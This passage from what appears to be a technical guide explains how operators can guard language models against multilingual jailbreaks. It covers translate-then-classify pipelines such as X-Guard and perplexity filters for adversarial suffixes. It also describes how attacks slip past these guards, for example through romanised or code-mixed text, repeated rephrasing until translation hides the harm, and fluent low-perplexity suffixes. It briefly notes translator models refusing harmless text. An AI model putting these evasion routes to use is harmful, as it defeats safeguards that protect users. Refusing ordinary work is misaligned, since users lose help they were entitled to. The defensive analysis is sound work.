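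Tuning Llama for translation improved results in 11 of the 17 languages and made the model refuse less often. Most of the gains were in high-resource languages, and the tuned model did worse in some low-resource ones. An operator can't assume that more translation training will help speakers of low-resource languages, who most need it.

X-Guard's developers chose mBART-50, a dedicated model that could already translate 49 languages into English. They suspected that it had seen little harmful text in training and would translate such text badly, so they built a dataset to fine-tune it. They took about 39,000 responses from two safety datasets and translated them into 132 languages with Google Cloud Translation, producing about five million pairs of foreign and English text. They then fine-tuned mBART-50 on one million of these pairs.

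The extra training raised BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 39.7 for the languages mBART-50 already supported and from 3.6 to 19.1 for the new ones. Even after training, the new languages scored lower than the others had before it.

### Choosing a classifier

Once the prompt is in English, an operator can filter it with a small classifier or a language-model judge. A small classifier takes little compute and produces a continuous score, so the operator can choose a threshold for each language. A judge can apply a written policy, which the operator can change without training anything, and can output an explanation with its verdict. But many judges return only a label, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

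X-Guard uses a judge trained for this one task. Its developers had five models and moderation tools label about 100,000 texts, and counted a text as unsafe if at least two of them labeled it unsafe. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, to write a short assessment followed by a label and the categories of harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct labels, correct categories and assessments of at least three sentences. With reinforcement learning alone, the model did not learn to reason properly. No person checked the training labels, so the judge would have learned any errors that the labeling models and tools shared.

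Hasan and colleagues combine three smaller models instead. One compares the translated prompt with an index of known harmful and safe prompts. Another is a classifier trained on jailbreaks. The last, a model trained to tell whether one statement follows from another, estimates whether the prompt fits the description "harmful". A weighted sum gives the risk score *S*:

*S* = *w*₁*P*<sub>C</sub> + *w*₂*R* + *w*₃*P*<sub>Z</sub>

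Here *P*<sub>C</sub> is the classifier's probability of harm, *R* is the similarity to known attacks, *P*<sub>Z</sub> is the last model's estimate, and the weights *w* set how much each counts. A new attack that the classifier misses may still resemble a known attack in the index.

The paper reports detection rates from 94.3% to 99.5% and false positive rates from 0.6% to 2.1% in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi. None of these results covers a low-resource language. The rates may also be too high, because the paper describes one of its datasets as both training data and held-out test data. The system cuts each translated prompt to 64 tokens, a few dozen words, so it would not read anything harmful after that point. Any classifier an operator chooses should read long prompts to the end, in overlapping sections if necessary.

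### Blocking or passing the prompt

Hasan and colleagues' system sends a prompt to a human reviewer, instead of blocking or passing it, when the score is close to the threshold or the three models disagree. If the reviewer confirms an attack, the system adds it to the index immediately, without retraining. The researchers report that adding 500 new attacks raised recall by 4.2% and reduced false positives by 11%.

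The reviewer needs to see the original text as well as the translation, and be able to read both. A reviewer who relies on the translation alone will repeat the guard's mistake whenever the translation is wrong. Few services can find reviewers for every language, and a small language community could generate more wrong flags than the few available speakers of that language can review.

The operator must also decide what to do when the translator returns nothing, refuses or times out. Passing these prompts lets an attacker bypass the filter by breaking the translator, while blocking them makes users think they are being accused of misuse when the fault is technical. The operator can avoid both problems in most cases by retrying with a different translator and then running a guard that reads the original prompt.

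### Which text the protected model reads

In one design, only the guard receives the English translation, and the protected model answers the original prompt. In the other, both receive the translation, and the pipeline translates the protected model's answer back into the user's language.

Ordinary users are better off if only the guard uses the translation. A clumsy translation can lead to a wrong flag, but if the prompt passes, it has no effect on the answer. The translation also doesn't have to be good. In one X-Guard example, a Maithili request about burning down a government office became a confused passage partly about Gaza. The guard still flagged it because the translation conveyed the idea of damaging a building, but a model answering from that English would have been answering a different question.

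This design can fail because the guard and the protected model receive different texts. If the translation loses the harmful meaning, the guard passes the prompt, and the protected model receives the harmful original. The only defense left is that model's safety training in the original language, whose weakness the pipeline was meant to compensate for.

Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts arrive and the harmful meaning survives translation in 900 of them. The guard catches 90% of those 900, and 10% of the other 100 by luck:

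| | Only the guard reads English | The protected model reads English too |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 820 | 820 |
| Passed, and still harmful in the text the model reads | 180 | 90 |
| Passed, but no longer harmful in the text the model reads | 0 | 90 |

When the protected model answers the English translation, an attacker whose prompt loses its meaning in translation gets an answer to something else. The other 90 prompts reach the model in English, the language in which it has had the most safety training. That could prevent many harmful answers from a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which was far safer in English than in Bengali on the plain requests that Atil and colleagues tested.

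However, the benefit depends on the model and the attack. In the same tests, Qwen2.5 7B was much less safe when given jailbreak prompts in English than in Telugu. Translating a jailbreak into clear English could help such a model follow it, although translation would probably also damage any optimised string the attack relied on.

This design translates both the user's question and the model's answer, which can change names, tone and levels of politeness for ordinary users. It also makes some tasks unworkable, such as correcting the grammar of a Swahili letter or explaining a Bengali pun. These problems are worst in languages where translation is poor. The design therefore suits narrow services, such as a help desk that answers factual questions, and protected models that handle the user's language poorly anyway. For a general assistant, it is usually better to give the model the original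 question and add a guard on the response, so that the operator has another chance to catch harmful content that the translation obscured.

### How well X-Guard performs

X-Guard's developers tested the complete system by translating 500 responses from a model without safety training into 132 languages. Accuracy was 97.20% on English text and averaged 70.38% across the 132 languages. The weighted F1 for naming the type of harm also fell, from 68.5 in English to 52.4 overall. The same guard judges the text in both cases, so most of the 27-point accuracy gap must come from the steps before it. The developers traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

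They also compared X-Guard with Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads the original text and supports English and the other seven single languages in the table.

| Accuracy (%) | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.20 | 92.40 |
| Hindi | 84.97 | 72.80 |
| German | 82.77 | 79.00 |
| Portuguese | 81.56 | 80.20 |
| Thai | 80.96 | 75.00 |
| Italian | 73.09 | 80.40 |
| Spanish | 70.80 | 80.60 |
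| French | 70.40 | 87.20 |
| Mixed-language prompts | 83.00 | 62.00 |

Outside English, X-Guard was more accurate in four of the seven languages and Llama Guard in three. Llama Guard's average accuracy across the seven was slightly higher, at 79.3% against 77.8%. With about 500 texts per language, the small difference in Portuguese could be due to chance, but the gaps in Hindi, Spanish and French are too large to be explained by chance.

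The French result is the most informative because French is among the easiest languages to translate into English, and many systems do it well. Yet X-Guard was nearly 27 points less accurate in French than in English. This points to a fault in its translator, which the developers had extended from about 50 languages to 132. An operator that serves only a few languages might do much better with the same guard and a stronger translator. The result also shows why a pipeline that covers many languages needs testing in the easy ones as well as the hard ones.

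The test favoured X-Guard in two ways. Its texts were translated from English, which helps any defence that translates. Its correct labels came from the kind of jury whose verdicts X-Guard was trained to reproduce, while Llama Guard was trained on a different definition of harm. The developers don't report false positive rates, so the scores don't show how many errors were missed attacks and how many were harmless texts wrongly flagged.

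To test mixed-language prompts, the developers built 100 sandwich prompts from questions in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, half of them entirely harmless. X-Guard classified 83% correctly and Llama Guard 62%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few prompts. But Llama Guard supports none of these five languages, so the result partly reflects X-Guard's wider coverage. All the prompts also followed one template, in which each question was written in a single language, and X-Guard's splitting step handles that pattern best.

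### When translation beats classifying the original

X-Guard and Llama Guard differ in size, training data and definition of harm, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of translation. Bell and colleagues came closer to isolating it by testing 27 pipelines, built from five translators and nine classifiers, on comments that people wrote in 17 languages and human annotators labelled. Some pipelines translated each comment into English before classifying it, and others classified the original.

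Most pipelines were measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table gives the best result of each kind and orders languages by their number of documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text. "Matched" classifiers, unlike "unmatched" ones, were trained on data from the same source as the test.

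| Language | Web documents (millions) | Translated | Original, unmatched classifier | Original, matched classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.3 | 0.99 | – | 0.88 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.45 | 0.42 | – |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.49 | 0.43 | – |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.45 | 0.38 | – |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 | – |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | 0.44 | 0.44 | – |
| Hindi | 20.6 | 0.44 | 0.46 | – |
| Thai | 35.9 | 0.67 | 0.57 | – |
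| Ukrainian | 47.6 | 0.85 | 0.64 | – |
| Arabic | 57.8 | 0.89 | 0.92 | – |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | 0.79 | 0.69 | – |
| Italian | 219.1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| German | 427.7 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Translation beat unmatched classifiers in 13 of 16 languages and beat matched classifiers in three of seven (Amharic, Turkish and German). Most operators have no labelled data that resembles their own traffic, so the comparison with unmatched classifiers is closer to their situation. That comparison gave translation an advantage, because the researchers could pick the best of many combinations of translator and classifier. When they used the same multilingual classifier with and without translation, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

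Four of translation's 13 wins mean little because both methods scored below 0.5, worse than chance, in those languages (Kannada, Telugu, Malayalam and Tamil). Both also scored below 0.5 in Hindi, and the scores for all five languages come from one dataset of Indian social-media comments. Scores consistently below chance suggest a problem with the data, such as reversed labels, more than a failure of translation. If the labels were reversed, classifying the original text would have won in those four languages and translation would have won in Hindi. In the ten languages where at least one method did better than chance, translation won nine times and lost only in Arabic.

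The researchers compared one English classifier on translations with one multilingual classifier on the original texts. Translation's advantage grew with the amount of text available in a language, and this trend held for all four translators they examined. The advantage also grew with translation quality. Translation therefore helps least in low-resource languages, where a defence is most needed. The trend with text availability is uncertain, because most of the languages with little text come from the same doubtful dataset.

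Bell and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. In six of seven low-resource languages, translating a comment and giving it to a small English classifier was more accurate than using the judge, whether the judge read the original or the translation. The small English classifier can beat the judge even in languages where translation offers little advantage over a multilingual classifier, as tends to happen in low-resource languages, because a poor translation affects both the English classifier and the judge when they both read it.

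The result is nevertheless weak evidence against judges. The best pipelines scored below chance in six of the seven languages with the least text. The researchers also tried only one judge, a small model from 2024 with a one-line definition of the task. A larger model with a detailed policy could do better. An operator choosing between the two should test both on its own translated prompts.

The study measured toxicity, which differs from what a jailbreak defence has to detect. A classifier can recognise many toxic comments from a few hostile words, such as insults or slurs. But a harmful request can be polite, and a jailbreak may hide its purpose in a long story or a set of rules. Small toxicity classifiers would miss many such prompts in any language. One strength of the comparison over X-Guard's test is that people wrote the comments in their own languages.

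## What translation loses and how attacks slip through

An English-only guard checks only the translation of a prompt. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, distinguishes "deleted toxicity", where a translation contains fewer toxic items than its source, from "added toxicity", where it contains more. In a translate-then-filter pipeline, deleted toxicity lets harmful prompts through, and added toxicity blocks innocent users.

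### How often translation changes the verdict

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used language models to translate 1,213 safety prompts from English into 11 languages. Gemma 3 12B then labelled each version separately as harmful or benign. It gave the translation the same label as the English in 92.6% of cases. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign after translation, ranging from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian. Most label changes came from borderline prompts, and plainly harmful requests almost never changed label.

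Translation didn't cause all of these changes. Gemma's labels differed from the benchmarks' on 11.3% of the English prompts, and its accuracy was at most 3.5 points lower on translations than on English. The researchers treat that drop as a rough indication of how much translation changes labels. They translated clean English text into other languages, but a guard's translator translates into English, often from informal text, and could easily do worse.

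Translation failures explain X-Guard's low safety scores in several languages. Its translator did much worse in the languages added during tuning, with a BLEU of 19.07 against 39.72 in the others. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) doesn't state a false positive rate, but one can be calculated from the results in its appendix. Outside English, the pipeline missed 35% of harmful texts and flagged 23% of harmless ones, compared with 4% and 1% in English.

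Upadhayay and Behzadan also measured translation edit rate, the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. It averaged 373% for the known languages and 343% for the new ones. A rate above 100% is possible only if the translation is longer than the reference, so some outputs must have been much longer than their source, as happens when a model repeats itself or invents text. An operator can catch such outputs by comparing the lengths of source and translation, and retry when the ratio is unusual for the language. Upadhayay and Behzadan themselves propose identifying the language first and then using a translator specialised for it.

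### The wrong source language

Ojo and colleagues tested langdetect, the language identifier in X-Guard, on professionally translated sentences. Its F1 was 99.7 in the 44 languages it supported, but 21.4 across all 201 languages. *ConLID* (2025), which presents an identifier for low-resource languages, found that most errors assign a text to a higher-resource language. Identifiers usually confuse a language with fewer than five others, although ConLID's model mistook one Quechuan language of Ecuador for 15 others.

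Closely related languages cause a milder problem. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collects short sentences that are correct in both languages of a pair. GlotLID labelled 97% of the shared Portuguese and Galician sentences as Portuguese, and 83% of the shared Czech and Slovak ones as Czech. Mislabelling such a sentence may do little harm to its translation, because it is valid in either language. The risk is greater if the pipeline sets the language of a whole conversation from a short first message, and then translates later Slovak messages as Czech.

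The language identifier may have mislabeled a prompt if its top two languages score nearly the same or if the translation still contains many source words. The pipeline can then translate the prompt from both candidate languages and compare the guard's results. If they differ, the pipeline can use the result from a guard that runs on the original text. Most languages are commonly confused with only a few others, so the operator can list these in advance.

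### Romanised text and dialect

Many people write Bengali, Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, especially on phones. Language identifiers that rely on a language's usual script can fail on this romanised text. When Tichý and Libovický converted Bulgarian, Macedonian, Russian and Serbian text into Latin letters, the F1 scores of fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID all fell from nearly perfect to zero. Missing accents lowered scores much less, and most stayed above 0.80.

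Models that read the original text can also miss harm when it is romanised. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested six general language models as classifiers on the same prompts in Bengali script and in Latin letters. On average, the models labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts safe in Bengali script and 63.4% in romanised form. The share rose only from 47% to 49% for Gemma 4 31B, but from 49% to 88% for Command A+. These models classified the text without translating it, but the difference between them suggests that an operator should test any general model on romanised text before using it as a translator.

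Text is likely to be romanised if it uses Latin letters, the user normally writes in another script, and its language label is low-confidence or implausible. The pipeline can convert the text to its usual script before translating it, or send it to a translator that has passed a test on romanised text.

Dialect is harder to handle because the translation may look good even when it has lost meaning. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), a study of hateful memes, found that translation from Arabic into English often turned dialect expressions and regional political references into neutral phrases that no longer triggered a hate label. Human raters generally found the study's translations linguistically correct, but the translations preserved meaning less consistently. Checking the English for fluency won't reveal this loss, so speakers of the dialect have to compare a sample of messages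 with their translations. The operator can then use their corrections to choose or tune a translator.

### Mixed languages

When a message mixes languages, a pipeline may translate the main language and leave the rest untranslated. Code-switching had a smaller average effect than romanisation in Kabir and colleagues' tests, raising the share of unsafe prompts labelled safe from 47.0% to 49.1%. But all six models flagged one request about disposing of a corpse when it was written in Bengali script, and five of them passed the mixed version. The researchers made the mixed prompts by automatically swapping in translated words, so the prompts don't follow the grammar of natural code-switching.

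Translating mixed-language prompts fully into English can help safety filters catch some unsafe prompts they would otherwise miss. *Going PLACES* (2026) studied prompts that people in the Global South wrote to test image generators. The researchers translated the non-English parts into English and ran safety filters on both versions. They report that 2.13% of prompts were flagged as unsafe in English but passed as safe in their original mixed form.

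A translation has visibly failed when it still contains untranslated text. Automatic format checks can miss this, as Al Sahili and colleagues found when 1.2% of their translations, mostly short questions, were still in English. A pipeline should run language identification on the translator's output as well as its input. If more than names and technical terms remain untranslated, it can send the whole message to a general language model and instruct it to translate every part.

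### Slang, euphemism and culturally specific harm

Translation may miss what a speaker means even when it gets every word right. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that X-Guard struggles with native slang and culturally specific harm, partly because its training data came from Google's translation service. In the meme study, sarcasm in Bengali often became a harmless statement in English. Translation may also lose implicit and context-dependent toxicity, according to *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), a paper on the colloquial English of Singapore. Singlish poses a further risk because a language identifier could label it English and send it to the guard untranslated.

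Even a correct translation can change how threatening a request sounds. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts for Zhang and colleagues and found that five came across as less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual in the speakers' own culture. The sample was small and consisted of unusual prompts translated out of English, so it can't show how often the problem occurs.

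The English output usually shows no sign of this kind of error. The operator needs speakers of the language to collect current slang and euphemisms. When one of these terms appears, the operator can give the guard a short note on it alongside the translation. A note works better than an automatic block because most slang words for drugs or weapons also have innocent meanings. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that current methods can suppress legitimate dialect, code-switching and expressions of identity.

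### Harmful wording softened

Translators sometimes replace a specific harmful word with a milder one. In one of the MultiJail prompts that Zhang and colleagues examined, "roofie a drink", which means to drug it, had become "steal a drink". A guard that read only the milder version might classify the request as petty theft. Safety training may also make a general language model soften text. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) describes how such training can lead models to reject or modify harmful content.

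Al Sahili and colleagues used Gemma to compare each translation with its source, and it flagged only 0.3% of safety and conversational texts as softened. They caution that model judges are lenient. Their translation prompt told the model to preserve the intent of each request, an instruction operators can copy at no cost.

Automatic quality scores offer limited help. Tools such as CometKiwi estimate translation quality without a reference translation, but their scores aren't comparable across languages, so each language needs its own threshold. One wrong word in a long message may also barely change the score. Another check could be to run a toxicity classifier on both source and translation and look for a drop in toxicity. *Omnilingual MT* includes a classifier for 1,600 languages, with an average AUC of 0.86. It detects profanity and language that may incite hate, violence or abuse, but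 a polite request for help with drugging someone contains neither.

### Harmless wording made to look harmful

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced the NLLB translation models, attributes added toxicity to mistranslated words and to words with no basis in the source. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) measured added toxicity in translations of about 472,000 English sentences into 164 languages. The rate ranged from 0% to 5% across languages and tended to be highest in low-resource ones. Sentences about sexual orientation, gender and ability were among the most affected. Rates may differ for translation into English, but the pattern suggests that people discussing their own identity or disability could be wrongly blocked most often.

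In a constructed example, a parent asks in Swahili, "Nawezaje kumpiga picha mtoto wangu akiwa amelala?", which means "How can I photograph my child while she is asleep?" The verb *kupiga* means "to hit", but with *picha*, "picture", it means "to photograph". A weak translator gives the verb its most common meaning and drops the noun, producing "How can I hit my child while she is asleep?" The guard correctly classifies this English sentence as a request to harm a child, and the pipeline blocks the parent's question.

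Raising the guard's threshold wouldn't help, because the mistranslated English justifies a confident verdict. Back-translation, which turns the English back into Swahili to compare it with the original, might not help either. The result would differ from the parent's question by only one word in seven, so a score based on overlap would be high. A second translator trained on different data is less likely to make the same mistake. If the guard gives the opposite verdict on the second translation, the pipeline can pass the original to a guard that works in Swahili or to a human reviewer.

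### Context lost between messages

Some chat messages make sense only when read with earlier ones. Japanese and Korean speakers often omit the subject or object once it is clear, and Swahili uses the same pronouns for men and women. A translator that receives each message alone has to guess what is missing. It may also translate an ambiguous word one way in the first message and another way in the third, so that the guard can't connect the two messages. This makes it easier for attackers to hide a harmful request by spreading it over several turns.

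Signs of lost context include vague pronouns and key terms that change from one message to the next. The remedy is to show the translator the earlier messages and give the guard the whole translated conversation. But translators can drop parts of long inputs. When Al Sahili and colleagues translated real conversations, some outputs had the correct format but lacked whole messages. They therefore required a non-empty translation of every message, in the original order, and retranslated failed conversations from the English source instead of patching the incomplete output. A live pipeline can apply the same checks.

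### When the translator refuses

Bell and colleagues used a classifier to measure how often Llama 3.1 8B, a safety-tuned model, refused to translate a mix of toxic and harmless comments. The refusal rate was highest in Thai, where their chart's scale reaches 20%. The scale reaches only 5% for eight other languages, including Hindi, German and Russian, and 0.3% for another eight, including Amharic, Tamil and Arabic. Annotators checked some of the detected refusals and confirmed all of those in Thai and German, but only 75% in Malayalam and 40% in Arabic.

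Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language. The tuned model produced a valid translation for every previously refused comment the annotators checked. But in the pipeline results, the training made detection less accurate in some low-resource languages, so an operator should measure refusals and detection accuracy separately.

If the translation model refuses a harmful prompt, the pipeline may mistake the refusal for the translation. The guard then labels this harmless English text safe, and the harmful original goes to the protected model. The operator can prevent this by running a refusal detector on every translator output and never counting a refusal as a successful translation.

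Translators sometimes refuse innocent text, so a refusal is not a reliable warning of an attack. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, returned nothing for 0.55% and 0.12% of translations, respectively, of a standard set of test sentences. The refused sentences touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives and manslaughter. One about an exploding apartment was translated from English into Polish but triggered the safety filter for the Czech translation.

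Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its translator refuses 0.55% of the harmless ones, or about 5,500. If the translator also refused every harmful prompt, about 15% of all refusals would be of harmful prompts. If it refused only a fifth of the harmful prompts, the share would be 3.5%. Both figures are far above the 0.1% of all prompts that are harmful, so a refusal justifies a closer check, but it is too weak a signal to justify blocking the prompt.

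The absence of a refusal is even less informative. Bell and colleagues found the lowest refusal rates mainly in languages with little text, possibly because Llama's safety training is weakest there. Part of the pattern may instead reflect the use of different datasets for different languages. If weaker safety training is the cause, a translator's refusals would be least useful in the languages where the protected model most needs help.

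### Guard and protected model read different texts

When only the guard receives the translation, the danger is greatest where the protected model understands more than the translator. The protected model is often larger and trained on far more informal text, so it may understand romanised words, slang or a dialect that the translator turns into nonsense. Replacing the protected model with one that knows more languages can widen this gap even if the rest of the pipeline stays the same, so the operator should repeat the tests after every model update.

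Kabir and colleagues' results suggest that protected models can understand harmful requests in forms that classifiers often miss. GPT-4.1 mini responded appropriately to 68.3% of the most severe prompts in Bengali script but only 51.9% in romanised form. Other models seemed safer on romanised prompts mainly because they didn't understand them. Giving the filter and the protected model the same text solves only part of the problem. Filtering each model's prompts with its own classifications reduced harmful compliance by only about five percentage points.

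Attackers can also try different phrasings until translation hides the harm in one. Suppose this happens with 6.7% of phrasings, the share of label changes that Al Sahili and colleagues found. If each phrasing succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who tries ten has about a 50% chance of getting at least one past even a perfect guard. Real phrasings aren't independent, and the protected model may still refuse, but an average error rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker. Operators can make this harder by limiting repeated attempts after a block.

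An incomplete or doubtful translation should be handled like a translator's refusal, first with a second translator and then with a guard that reads the original text. A fluent mistranslation shows no sign of error, so a guard on the protected model's response has to catch it.

### What translating for both costs the user

Giving the translation to the protected model as well as the guard removes the mismatch, but every translation error can then affect the answer. If the Swahili parent's mistranslated question got past the guard, the model would probably respond with a warning about child abuse, and the parent would have no way of knowing why.

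The effect of translation on ordinary answers depends on the language. *No One Fits All* (2026) compared translating questions first with answering them directly in the user's language. Translation helped most in low-resource languages and made little difference in high-resource ones, even though translation quality was worst in the low-resource languages. A model that is weak in a language may gain more from working in English than it loses through poor translation.

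Al Sahili and colleagues' maths tests show how large that weakness can be. Llama 3.1 8B solved 44% of problems in English, 30% in Bengali and 24% in Arabic, although a length limit cut off more of the non-English answers. A Bengali speaker could get better maths help through translation. But tests with one correct answer can't measure changes in tone or politeness. Before choosing this design, an operator should have speakers of the language compare translated and direct answers to the kinds of questions its users ask.

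## Setting up a perplexity filter and what it catches

A perplexity filter doesn't need a translator because it measures how predictable a prompt is, not its meaning. Researchers developed it to detect adversarial suffixes, and it catches most of the gibberish ones but does almost nothing against harmful requests in ordinary language.

### The formula

For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is:

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

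The scoring model reads the text in order and, at each position, gives every possible next token a probability. The filter looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and takes the exponential.

Suppose the scoring model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their geometric mean is 0.1, and perplexity is one divided by that mean, so the text has a perplexity of 10. The result would be the same if each token had been one of ten equally likely options. Fluent English often scores in the tens, while a string of unrelated word fragments can score in the thousands.

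Perplexity scores from different models aren't comparable, because each model splits text into tokens and predicts them differently. An operator who changes the scoring model has to set the threshold again.

### Choosing a scoring model

The two usual versions of the filter, one for whole prompts and one for short windows of text, come from Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They used each protected model to score its own prompts, which adds little computation because the model already computes the necessary probabilities when it reads a prompt.

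Operators who can't get these probabilities from the protected model need a separate scoring model, which can be small. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a model from 2019. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language models, uses a larger version of GPT-2. Its perplexity filter is for English only, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *Jailbreak Protection*.

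The choice of scoring model affects how often the filter blocks ordinary users. Jain and colleagues used the same rule to set the threshold for five models and ran the filter on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The filter wrongly flagged 2.7% of them with Falcon as the scoring model and 11.1% with Vicuna.

### Setting the threshold

As with other defences that produce a score, the operator can set the threshold to flag an acceptable share of harmless prompts. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) set it to flag 1% of harmless emails. They warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a threshold set on emails could block many programmers' prompts.

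Some developers set the threshold from attacks instead. NVIDIA scored 50 prompts containing adversarial strings and took the second-lowest score, 1,845.65, as its default. The filter catches 49 of those 50 prompts, but only because NVIDIA chose the threshold to do so. Its false positive rate of 0.04% on harmless, mostly English prompts is more informative, although an operator's traffic may differ.

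Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests without suffixes, so all of those requests pass by design. This suited their experiment, which tested whether the filter could detect the suffix. But the recall they report applies only to prompts with a suffix, and an operator who copies the rule gets no protection against someone who simply asks for something harmful.

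Lowering the threshold would not solve this. On average, about one in 16 ordinary AlpacaEval instructions had a higher perplexity than every harmful request in AdvBench. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful requests would also block a large share of harmless prompts.

### Whole prompts or windows

A long stretch of ordinary text can hide a suffix from a filter that scores the whole prompt. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 60, which many harmless prompts exceed.

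A windowed filter splits the prompt into short consecutive pieces, scores each one and flags the prompt if any piece exceeds the threshold. In the example, a window that covered only the suffix would score about 5,000. Jain and colleagues used windows of 10 tokens, which worked best on average against suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. Shi and colleagues got the best results with windows of 20 tokens. Windows much longer than the suffix mix it with ordinary text, while very short ones can be flagged because of a single rare word.

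The operator has to set a separate threshold for windows, using the highest-scoring window in each harmless prompt. Long prompts contain more windows, so they are more likely to trigger a false alarm. The sample of harmless prompts should therefore include some as long as those the service receives.

Operators can also reduce dilution by scoring only the text an attacker could have written. Shi and colleagues scored a retrieved email separately from the user's request, and NVIDIA's filter scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately. NVIDIA's filter ignores prompts of 20 words or fewer. If the server that computes the scores stops responding, the filter lets every prompt through without a visible error, so operators need to monitor that server.

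### How well it catches gibberish suffixes

Jain and colleagues tested the filter on suffixes made by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated method that changes a suffix token by token until the model stops refusing. On one of the five models, 1% of the prompts with suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed on the other four. The windowed filter caught all the prompts with suffixes.

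The whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of AlpacaEval instructions, and the windowed one 8.9%. At that rate, the whole-prompt filter would wrongly flag about 63,000 of every million harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues called the filter "heavy-handed" when used alone and suggested passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

To find the source of the false positives, Alon and Kamfonas compared about 1,400 GCG prompts with some 175,000 ordinary ones from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematical expressions, misspellings or non-English words.

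Attacks with suffixes are usually longer than that, because the suffix follows a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on two numbers, the perplexity of the prompt and its length in tokens. They measured it by F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall than to precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

On the test set, a perplexity threshold of 1,000 had an F2 score of 87.2%. The classifier, which uses both perplexity and prompt length, scored 94.2% and caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks. Measuring length takes almost no extra computation, so an operator who can train a classifier on labelled attacks has little reason to use perplexity alone.

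The filter gave much weaker protection in a later test. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a comparison of jailbreak defences, used Llama 2 7B as the scoring model and set the threshold at the highest perplexity among 100 plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The filter let through 62% of GCG attacks. It also had the lowest false positive rate of the 13 defence configurations they compared, which suggests that the threshold was very high. A single odd prompt can determine a threshold based on the highest score in a small set, so using a percentile of perplexity scores from harmless traffic is safer.

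| Test | How the threshold was set | Suffix attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole prompts | Highest score among plain harmful requests | 99–100% | 6.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, windows | Highest window score among plain harmful requests | 100% | 8.9% |
| Alon and Kamfonas, perplexity alone | 1,000 | Nearly 90% | – |
| NVIDIA | Second-lowest score among the attacks | 98% | 0.04% |
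| Wang and colleagues | Highest score among plain harmful requests | 38% | – |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1% of harmless emails flagged | 75% | 1% |

### Suffixes that read naturally

An attacker who knows about the filter can look for a suffix that defeats refusal and has low perplexity. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding perplexity to the quantity that GCG minimises. With a moderate weight on perplexity, the suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. They also became much less effective at defeating refusal. Shorter suffixes did better. Those of 10 tokens had an average attack success rate of 52% before filtering, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter.

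In 2023, this was a reason for optimism, because the available optimisers struggled to meet both goals. Newer methods, such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, produce readable suffixes. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 attacks from five methods and the same number of harmless prompts, which they chose to have about the same range of perplexity as the readable attacks.

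With Llama 2 7B as the scoring model, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The best windowed filter had an F1 of 0.74, a poor result given that flagging every prompt in this balanced test would give 0.67. The matching makes the test harder than ordinary traffic, where many harmless prompts have lower perplexity. Still, the test shows that the filter is little help against attacks that are as fluent as a service's less predictable harmless prompts.

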